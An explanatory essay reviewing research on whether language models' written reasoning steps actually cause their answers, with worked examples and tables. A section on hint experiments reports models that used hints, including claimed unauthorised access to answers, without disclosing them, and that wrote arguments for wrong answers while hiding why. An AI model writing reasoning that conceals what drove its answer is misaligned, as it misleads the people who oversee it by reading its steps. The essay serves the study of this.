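An arrow means that changing the first thing can change the second. The direct route exists because the model can attend to the question when it writes its answer. To measure one route, an experimenter has to hold the other fixed. With a language model, the experimenter can do this by pasting the steps written for one question under a different question.

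Suppose the egg problem changes from three boxes to four, so the right answer goes from 31 to 43. The table gives invented probabilities that a model answers 43.

| | Step reads "3 × 12 = 36" | Step reads "4 × 12 = 48" |
|---|---|---|
| Question has three boxes | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Question has four boxes | 0.22 | 0.97 |

The direct effect comes from changing the question and keeping the old step. The mediated effect comes from keeping the old question and changing the step:

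direct effect = 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20

mediated effect = 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses these definitions, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and averages the effects over many questions. In the example, the step has three times the influence of the direct route. Changing both the question and the step raises the probability by 0.95, which is 0.15 more than the two effects combined, because this imaginary model is more likely to answer 43 when the question and the step agree.

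### Why a deleted step may still have mattered

Deleting a step is a simpler test, but it can understate the step's effect. Suppose the model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "So there are 36 eggs before any break". If an experimenter deletes either line, the model can still get 36 from the other. With invented numbers again, the probability of answering 31 might be 0.97 with both lines, 0.95 with either one missing and 0.40 with both missing. Each line seems to contribute only 0.02 when deleted alone, although together they contribute 0.57.

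Reasoning models repeat themselves a lot, so this problem is common. One remedy is to damage the other steps first, then test whether the remaining step can still lead the model to the answer.

Altering a step has a different weakness, which is that an unchanged answer is ambiguous. If an experimenter changes the line to "3 × 12 = 38" and the model still answers 31, the model may have ignored the line. If it could write more steps after the change, it may instead have corrected the mistake, in which case it used the line more carefully than a model that answered 33.

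### The first tests on a large model

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 sets of steps for each question, averaging four sentences each. In the truncation test, they cut the steps off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In the corruption test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

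In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its written steps to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. It had evidently used the false number, even though the question still contained the true one.

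The table shows four of the eight sets. The influence score is 0 if the answer always stayed the same, wherever the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and approaches 1 if the answer always changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Influence (truncation) | Influence (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
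| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written steps changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the school science questions. On the logic questions, the steps influenced the answers but raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, they made the answers worse.

The influence of the steps also depended on model size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion model did. In a separate test with addition problems, the steps had less influence in larger models and on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its steps when it can already answer without them. This is plausible, and it means that we can learn little about hard questions from finding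 that the steps don't affect answers to easy ones. The steps in this study were also very short by current standards.

### Steps with little effect in reasoning models

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested individual steps in the much longer output of reasoning models. They later updated the paper with newer models, and it now covers eleven, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. The test problems are mostly mathematics, from school to competition level.

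They altered numbers in the steps by small random amounts and had the model answer immediately after the step under test. They then measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. To deal with repetition, they tested every step in two ways. The necessity test alters the step and leaves the earlier steps intact. The sufficiency test alters the earlier steps and compares the intact step with an altered one. The score ignores whether each change is up or down and takes the average:

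score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

In the egg problem, altering the repeated line "So there are 36 eggs" might lower the model's confidence in 31 by only 0.02 if the earlier multiplication is intact. If the multiplication is wrong, the same line might raise that confidence from 0.20 to 0.80. The average of these two invented effects is 0.31, so the line would count as important under this method.

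On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine summarised these results by saying that between 30% and 60% of steps had "minimal causal impact". Many of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its own work.

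Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions. The model kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted high-scoring steps, so the score does track how much a step matters to the answer. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions, after which its steps on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. This is a reduction of a third, though they describe it as 66%.

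A low score still doesn't prove that a step had no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the score leaves out anything the step contributes through later steps. For example, "Let N be the number of eggs left" doesn't immediately help the model reach 31, but the rest of the solution may depend on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The reported shares are therefore better evidence of how many steps immediately change the answer than of how many the model could do without.

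In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference between the network's internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the states at a chosen step. This could make a model use a self-check it would otherwise have ignored, and so correct an earlier error. Whether a sentence affects the answer can therefore depend on the network's internal state, which makes it risky to judge a step by its wording.

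### The commitment boundary

A model may also settle on its answer long before it stops writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens in three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B). They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, one set of logic puzzles and one set of graduate-level science questions.

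They cut each solution after every sentence, closed the reasoning section and had the model answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

increase at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Confidence usually rose abruptly. On one of the mathematics sets, the largest jump in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached its boundary after 13–23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. After the boundary, the models often generated further doubts or checks, though the answer no longer changed.

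Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers either before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME contest. They kept only the text up to the boundary when altering numbers before it, and the whole solution when altering numbers after it. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the errors came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers altered, it stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

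The second pair of figures complicates the claim that the later steps have no influence. Errors in those steps changed the model's answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using them, even though it evidently didn't need them. Whether the steps count as idle therefore depends on whether the test deletes or alters them.

A self-check can also leave the answer unchanged because it finds no error. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total hasn't changed the total, but the second addition would have mattered if the first had been wrong. When a check changes the answer, the boundary comes later, so the checks after a boundary are mostly those that confirmed the answer. Before the boundary, the models sometimes held one answer with high confidence and then replaced it. On the same mathematics set, gpt-oss-20b's solutions with such a provisional answer were more than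 twice as long as those without one.

Detecting the boundary could save computation. The researchers trained a probe to recognise from the network's internal states when the model had settled on an answer, and estimated that stopping there would shorten the steps by up to 55%. This best case is the typical saving for Gemma on the kind of problem used to train the probe, where the probe never fired in a quarter of solutions and fired too early in 16%. With gpt-oss-20b, one setting saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's full accuracy, while a more cautious one saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

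The study also left out problems that the model could solve without any steps, and solutions in which the steps raised its confidence by less than 0.5. It can therefore show which steps influence the answer when the steps as a whole matter, but not how often a whole set of steps has no effect.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two steps from one solution to a geometry problem. One suggests there may be an error in how the problem was set up, and the other suggests the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and look equally promising. The first had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

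They measured this by letting the model continue many times from the same point. They estimated the chance of reaching the original answer from 50 continuations before a step and 50 after it, and called the difference the step's advantage:

advantage = chance after the step − chance before the step.

This test lets the model write the rest of its reasoning each time, unlike the tests that cut the steps short. A step counted as consequential if the researchers were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. They tested small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on 180 problems from six mathematics sets.

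Consequential steps were rare. For the smallest model with its long reasoning mode off, they made up 1.8% of the steps in the main test set, and the share was lower with that mode on. The hardest contest problems almost always produced at least one, while easier sets produced fewer. When a model reached the right answer, steps in which it dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, which suggests that some hesitant language affects the answer.

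Du and colleagues then had other language models read the solutions and pick out the consequential steps. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allows. Training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8–16% in right ones. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model states an answer that its earlier work doesn't support.

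The readers in this experiment were language models, so people might do better or worse. But the result supports a warning from Weiyan Shi, a researcher on the Northeastern and Berkeley study. Shi told Quanta Magazine that people should be careful when reviewing a model's steps because those steps may not be linked to the final output.

A step with zero advantage can still be essential. If a model writes "3 × 12 = 36" every time it is given the egg problem, its chance of reaching 31 is the same just before and just after that line. The line has zero advantage because the model was certain to write it, but the answer might depend on it completely. Du and colleagues make the same point about a step in a logic problem, and they treat advantage as a measure of how much a step changes the expected outcome.

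Du and colleagues don't always keep to this interpretation. With the long reasoning mode on, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and they conclude that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But every continuation in the test included the remaining steps, so a high chance of success at the start may mean only that the model can be relied on to write the steps it needs.

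### When the steps have to matter

Some problems require too many successive steps for a model to solve without writing anything down. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes a token, though it can do a vast number in parallel. On the next pass, the model can read that token and continue from there.

The important quantity is the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. Adding four numbers takes three additions but only two stages, because two of the additions can happen at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes only ten stages. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Computer scientists widely believe that planning a series of decisions with partly random outcomes is one of them.

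William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed how written steps extend what a transformer can compute. A transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems that need few sequential stages, however long the problem is. If it can write more steps as the problem grows, it can also solve problems that computer scientists believe it couldn't otherwise solve. These results concern what some setting of the weights could do. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, and they don't establish the length at which a particular model will begin to need its steps.

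*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure for the second purpose. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are its tokens. The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network without being enormously larger. Without this size limit, a giant table of stored answers, like Block's lookup machine, would count as a shallow way to compute anything.

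Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper limit. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion weights, the researchers calculated

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this gives 11,662. The limit for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger model's limit, so a long question doesn't give it much more room to reason silently.

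The egg problem needs two operations in sequence, a multiplication and a subtraction. A limit in the thousands therefore gives no reason to expect a model to need written steps for such problems, and it is unsurprising if those steps don't affect the answer. The limit is generous, though, because a network uses many operations for what a person would consider one thought, and the true depth may be much lower than the calculated maximum.

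Other designs could remove the need for readable steps. A recurrent network passes internal states from one token to the next, so its opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model that fed its internal states back into itself instead of writing tokens could also reason at length without producing anything readable, unless researchers found a way to interpret those states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present their measure partly as a way to see how much more reasoning a new design could do without readable steps.

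Even when a model must write something to solve a problem, the argument doesn't show which steps matter or that they mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat tokens as readable largely because models learn to write from human text. They accept that this assumption will weaken if developers greatly expand training that rewards only useful steps.

### Causing the answer and reporting its causes

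A written step can help cause an answer without faithfully reporting what caused it. An account can also be faithful without influencing the answer, as when a person sees at once that 31 eggs are left and afterwards writes down accurately how she did it. Lanham and colleagues make this point about post-hoc reasoning, which they treat as a reason for doubt rather than proof that the steps are false.

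Most tests of faithfulness add something to the question that should not affect the answer, then check whether the written steps mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always the same option. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers then followed this pattern, but the steps gave other reasons and never mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this result as the founding demonstration of unfaithful steps in modern models.

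In April 2025 Anthropic reported a similar experiment with two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated option A, or what looked like a file record containing the answer. When a model had used the hint, they checked whether its written steps mentioned it. Claude's steps did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For more troubling hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

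The steps that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. More training on hard mathematics and programming problems, with rewards for right answers, at first increased how often the models mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

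Anthropic acknowledges that the questions weren't hard enough to require written steps. Accepting an answer suggested by a professor takes almost no serial computation, so the model could go directly from the hint to the answer. The rates may be a poor guide to problems that a model can solve only by writing out its work.

Newer measurements are higher but hard to interpret. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared several families of reasoning models and found that, overall, they acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic judge and 82.6% according to another method applied to the same outputs. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had found for it. Differences in the questions, hints or judging could explain the higher rates, so they don't establish that models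 have become more faithful.

*Lie to Me* more consistently finds that models often acknowledge a hint in their steps but leave it out of the answer they give the user. When a commercial model shows only a summary of its steps, the summary may likewise omit a hint that appeared in the original.

### How steps can carry a hint without mentioning it

Written steps that leave out a hint may still have led the model to its answer. Suppose the egg problem offers 31, 33 and 36 as options, and a note says that a professor favours 33. The model writes "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 5 = 33" and chooses 33, without mentioning the professor. The steps leave out the reason for the mistake, but the mistake may still have led the model to 33. An experimenter could check by removing the note and pasting those two sums under the question. If the model still chooses 33, the hint can influence the answer through the steps.

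Zaman and Srivastava did this with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, on questions about general knowledge and school science. They calculated the direct effect by adding the hint and keeping the steps the model had written without it. For the mediated effect, they removed the hint and kept the steps the model had written when the hint was present. They used only steps that didn't mention the hint.

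With the professor hint, the mediated effect was above zero for every model and question set, though it was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. Most of the influence was direct when a file record stated the answer outright, but more of it went through the steps when the researchers marked the suggested option with black squares. The steps could also affect the answer by making the other options less likely, as when a model writes an objection to the answer it would otherwise have given.

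By the standard of a hint test, the same steps are unfaithful. They would mislead anyone reading them to find out whether the professor had influenced the model. But they did affect the answer, and a reader who checked the arithmetic could discover that the answer was wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava are less convincing when they argue that steps often leave out a hint merely because an explanation has to be short. They had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. But if a model mentions the hint in only one attempt in ten, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

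1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

A model can therefore have a high figure and still usually leave the hint out, and a user who sees one answer gets only one attempt. The rise also appeared mainly with the professor hint, and hardly at all in the small models with the other two hints. The automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions, but the results on whether the steps mattered still held for steps that contained none of the hint's words.

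Their title is a reply to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written steps can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. The mediation results don't refute this, because steps that carry part of a hint's influence still don't fully explain the answer, and a reader can't tell from the text how much is missing.

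Du and colleagues also had the smallest Qwen3 model, in its long reasoning mode, read 100 stories about personal disputes and judge whether the narrator was in the wrong, with and without a hint. Without the hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. This does not necessarily conflict with the mediated effects, because advantage measures what a step adds to what the model was already likely to do. Once the hint is in the question, the model may reliably write an argument for the suggested verdict, so no single sentence changes the odds. The argument as a whole could still affect the verdict, and testing that would require pasting it under the same story without the hint.

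## Whether the steps work through what they say

A singer can shatter a glass by singing a word at a high enough pitch, but the word's meaning contributes nothing to the breaking. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and *Dretske and the causality of reasons* begins its criticism of his theory with it. Similarly, a model's answer could depend on the line "3 × 12 = 36" even if the information about the eggs in it plays no part.

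### What triggers a response and what shaped it

A network multiplies and adds numbers, and the results are the same whatever the numbers stand for, so it is hard to see how meaning could affect what a machine does. The same difficulty applies to brains, since nerve cells respond to chemicals and voltages.

Dretske's solution distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off a response, while a structuring cause explains why the system responds in that way and not another. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), Ludwig uses a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heating, but the thermostat turns on the heater instead of the washing machine because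 somebody wired it to the heater.

Learning can also connect an internal state to a movement, and Dretske thinks meaning helps explain such connections. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs only when a bar is in front of it. Pressing the bar brings food, so learning connects this state to pressing. The state came to control pressing because it indicated the bar. In Dretske's view, this gave the state the function of indicating the bar, and so the state came to represent it. Events in the rat's nerves trigger each press, but what the state indicated explains why those events lead to pressing.

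Training could give the content of written steps a similar role. In people's worked solutions, a line often starts from the result of the line before, because people write down quantities they need. A network that carries the number forward will predict the next line better, so training strengthens the connections that carry it. Afterwards, the token "36" triggers the subtraction partly because "36" recorded a quantity in the training text. When Valmeekam's team trained maze models on swapped traces, the traces had no such link to the maze, so their meaning as descriptions of it can't have shaped the models' response.

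This stretches Dretske's theory, which is about internal states and requires that during learning the state never occurs without the thing it indicates. Worked solutions contain mistakes, so a version for language models can require only a reliable link. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses Nicholas Shea's more flexible idea that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. Training that rewards right answers strengthens whatever led to them, so it gives the content of a step a role only if using that content helped the model get answers right.

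Ludwig objects that, on Dretske's account, a state represents nothing until learning has connected it to a response, so the fact that it represents something can't explain the connection. The explanation is instead that the state used to indicate that thing. Ludwig is right about the order of events, but the objection matters little here. Even if only the past link between "36" and a quantity explains the connection, an account in terms of familiar strings of tokens alone leaves out that link.

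Experiments on a finished model can't reveal its training history. A network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would pass all the same tests. Philosophers discuss a similar case called Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by accident. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. Real models, however, do have a training history. If a model's answers follow the numbers in its steps, and its training favoured following them, it is reasonable to think that content helped shape the response.

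### Changing 36 to 38

Suppose a model has written "3 × 12 = 36" in the egg problem. An experimenter changes the 36 to 38 and lets the model continue.

- If it answers 33, it probably subtracted 5 from the number in the line.
- If it answers 31, it either bypassed the line or corrected it.
- If it answers anything else, the change probably just disturbed it.

Changing a step and checking whether the model gives the answer that follows from the new step is more informative than deleting the step. Deletion can show that a step affects the answer, but not that its meaning matters. Similarly, if a singer's note breaks a glass, playing a recording with the note cut out can show that the note mattered, even if only its pitch did. If she could break the glass into two pieces by singing "two" and into three by singing "three" at the same pitch, pitch alone wouldn't explain the result.

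*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a way to say what a success would show. We can describe the egg problem with a simple causal model:

total = boxes × eggs per box

left = total − broken

Setting the total to 38 in this simple model changes the number left to 33. If changing some part of the network has the same effect, and the results also match the simple model for other values, then that part plays the role of the total. The paper argues that, in at least some cases, this role captures the content of an internal state well. The relevant part may be a pattern spread over many units, so it can be harder to find than a number on a page.

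An answer of 33 would not prove understanding, since a pocket calculator could give it too. Using the number may even be evidence against understanding, because the question still says there are three boxes of 12. A person who understood it might reply that the line is wrong and that 31 eggs are left. The test detects whether the model uses the number, which a model that understands the problem may have good reason not to do.

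*Dretske and the causality of reasons* draws another difficulty from Dretske's comparison between a thermostat that turns on the heating because the temperature fell and a duke who stands up because the queen came in. Dutch has a word for "because" that fits only the thermostat (*doordat*) and another that fits only the duke (*aangezien*), since it implies that someone considered what to do. The two words show that "the model answered 33 because the line read 38" can mean two things, though they don't show that reasons aren't causes. The experiment supports only the weaker meaning, that the line caused the answer.

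### Lookups with invented names

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a test of this kind inside the network. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lists of facts about invented names, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each question took two to six lookups, and the model wrote down the result of each one.

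In a made-up example with two lookups, the list gives Velto as the guard of Grunkum, Basnik as the rival of Velto and Timpo as the rival of Sorvel. When asked for the rival of the guard of Grunkum, the model writes "Step 1: Velto", then "Step 2: Basnik", and answers Basnik.

The researchers then prepared a second version of the problem in which the guard of Grunkum is Sorvel. They ran the model on it until it wrote "Step 1: Sorvel", and saved the internal states at that name from one layer of the network. Next they returned to the original problem and replaced the states at "Velto" with the saved ones, a technique called activation patching. The text still contained "Velto", but from that layer upwards the network processed it as if it were "Sorvel". If the model used the name it had written, its answer should change to Timpo.

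They did this for each step of every problem that the model had solved correctly in the required format. Qwen3-4B had solved 224 of 250 problems this way, and the table shows how often its answer changed to the predicted one. The figures are for patches at layer 8, except for the fact in the question, where the paper gives one overall figure.

| What the researchers changed | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
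| Internal states at the name in a written step | 76.9% |
| Internal states at a random position elsewhere | 11.3% |
| Internal states at the original fact in the question | 83% |
| The written name itself, by editing the text | 88.2% |
| Internal states after the model had answered | 0% |

In another check, they patched in a name that came from a different problem and wasn't in the list of facts. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1–15% of cases, so it was usually looking up what followed from the inserted name rather than repeating it.

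The patches worked in the early and middle layers and had no effect by layer 20 of 36. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think that later tokens read the name from the lower layers, so a patch at layer 20 comes too late to change what they read.

They conclude that editing the text exaggerates how much the steps matter, because it changed the answer about 11 percentage points more often than patching did. In 111 of the cases they compared, the answer changed only when they edited the text, and in 14 it changed only when they patched. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for those with two lookups and 7 for those with six. They suggest that after an edit, the model may simply be rereading text that no longer fits the problem.

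But rereading a step and using what it says is exactly what the test is looking for. The gap may instead reflect a weakness of patching. A patch at one layer leaves the layers below it unchanged, so later tokens can still find "Velto" there. Even patching the original fact in the question, which they treat as the upper limit, worked less often than editing a written step. So 76.9% may be an underestimate. (They also say that patching a step achieved about 96% of this limit, but 76.9 is about 93% of 83.)

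Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% whether the problem needed two lookups or six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68% to 30%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that its steps stop contributing to its answers as the problems get harder. That would be surprising, since they tested only problems it had solved, so it would have had to do up to six lookups internally without using the steps it wrote. It is at least as likely that the patches failed more often in this model, or that the model made mistakes after the change. Editing the text worked 9 to 19 percentage points more often than patching in this model too.

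The paper is a short preprint about two small models from one family, and looking up names is much simpler than a proof or a long calculation. Still, the result is good evidence that Qwen3-4B uses the content of its steps on this task, because a change that merely disrupted the model would rarely lead it to the one name that follows from the altered step.

### Edits that models ignore

Results on other tasks are less favourable. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion weights on four tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, and the score is the weighted sum of the items. In another, it traces the values of variables through a short computer program and then gives the output. The team introduced an error into each checklist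 or trace that was right, corrected those that were wrong, and asked the model for the answer again.

The table shows how often the new answer fitted the edited steps.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 74% | 77% | 83% |
| Checking claims with sub-questions | 78% | 74% | 12% |
| Checking statements against a table | 59% | 64% | 77% |
| Tracing a computer program | 22% | 47% | 17% |

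Qwen3-4B followed 88% of text edits in the lookup problems but only 22% in program tracing. The largest Qwen model's output matched its own trace 74% of the time before the edit and 17% afterwards. Agreement between a model's steps and its answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from the steps.

Somov and colleagues attribute the results to whether the model can get the answer another way. A model that is good at programming can work out the output from the program itself, so it doesn't need the trace. The chemistry score is harder to get without adding up the checklist, and on that task the strongest models mostly followed the edits. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that steps matter less when a model can answer without them.

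The models may have noticed the errors and sensibly ignored them. The team tested a similar idea by telling two models that someone might have altered the steps, and that the steps should take priority over the original question. This instruction made little difference to program tracing and had mixed effects elsewhere. The models also followed introduced errors more readily than corrections, but we would expect the opposite if they were checking the steps carefully. However, the team could correct steps only where a model had made a mistake, so those problems may have been harder.

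Some failures came from the calculation rather than from ignoring the steps. When models passed the steps to a program that calculated the answer, most of the gap between the models' consistency before and after an edit disappeared. But a model can give the program a checklist by copying it, so the result shows that models can read and reproduce the edited steps, but not that they would reason from them without the program.

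Training can make models follow their steps more closely on some tasks. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that fit the edited steps over answers that didn't. On the chemistry task, the share of cases in which both the model's original answer and its new one fitted the steps rose from 52% to 73%. In Dretske's terms, the training was a structuring cause, and it rewarded the model for responding to the content of the steps. On the claim-checking task, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share of cases in which both answers fitted the steps stayed at about 30%.

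### Dots in place of steps

Models may sometimes use the words in their steps, but they can also learn to do without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers that solved problems after writing a row of dots but couldn't solve them without the dots.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model reads a list of codes and decides whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With the codes 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three codes add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1), and so do the second digits (5 + 2 + 3).

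A model can find three codes that cancel out by writing the sum of every pair and looking for a third code that cancels one of the sums. No sum depends on another, so the network can compute them all at the same time. With a row of dots in place of the written sums, it can add one pair at each dot, keep the result in its internal state, and check all the results when it answers.

The models had 34 million weights and four layers. On lists of twelve three-digit codes, models that wrote dots before answering were right 100% of the time, while those that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, despite five times as much training. On lists of six codes, the models could learn the task with or without dots, so the dots helped only once the problem was too big for a single pass.

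Pfau and colleagues also checked that the network was doing useful computation at the dots. They froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of them.

In a second task, the model had to count pairs of codes that added up to zero. The researchers had first shifted the digits by amounts revealed only at the end of the list. Accuracy was 95% with written steps, 94% with filler and 79% with neither. The filler repeated the scrambled codes with dots between them, so it added no new information.

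The models learned to use the meaningless dots only when they were also trained on meaningful steps that divided the problem into independent parts. For 3SUM, half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than with no dots. They also tried written steps closer to human working, in which the choice of each calculation depended on the previous result. Models trained on those steps failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs.

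Dots also don't let the network perform a longer sequence of dependent calculations. Writing "36" feeds the number back in at the bottom of the network, but a dot is the same whatever the network has just calculated, so it can't carry a result back.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) quantifies the difference for one problem, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It considers a simplified transformer in which each attention mechanism reads from a single earlier position. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the string's length N with written steps, but faster than any fixed power of N with dots. In the paper's experiment, dots also did not help transformers learn to handle longer strings.

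Pfau and colleagues note that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler dots on ordinary questions. They suggest that a larger model might still learn to use filler if its training text taught it suitable ways to divide problems.

### Reasoning in continuous internal states

Some researchers have removed the words from the reasoning steps but still feed the result of each step back into the start of the network. In 2024 Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which uses the network's final internal state as the next input, instead of a token chosen from that state. A later method, CODI, trains a model to answer this way while matching some of the internal states of another model that writes out its steps.

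These steps could in principle hold a number such as 36 without any token for it, but two causal studies suggest that they often have only a weak influence on the answer. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion weights to use either written steps or five Coconut steps. They then swapped the steps between multiple-choice questions. Swapping written steps reduced accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. Swapping Coconut steps reduced it by at most 3.4 percentage points, and in two models accuracy rose slightly.

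Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Coconut steps are placeholders and that the underlying model does the reasoning elsewhere. This is plausible for their test, but they trained the models on logic puzzles and tested them on general academic questions, many of which a model can answer from memory. With written steps, the drop came from the models following an argument written for a different question, which is hard to explain if the steps only gave the network more passes.

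Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that continuous reasoning steps influenced answers more in arithmetic than on common-sense questions. They tested Coconut and CODI with six continuous steps, replacing the state at one step with zeros. This changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models on GSM8K word problems, but mostly fewer than 10% on common-sense questions. Stronger models changed their answers less often.

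In models that wrote out their steps, each step mainly affected the next one, while with continuous steps, an early step often affected a late one directly. Li and colleagues also stopped the process early to see when they could read off the right answer. On common-sense questions, most of the answers the models ever got right were available within the first few steps, while on GSM8K later steps often still helped. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, finding information in an internal state doesn't show that the model uses it, so the early-stopping result needs support from the zeroing experiment.

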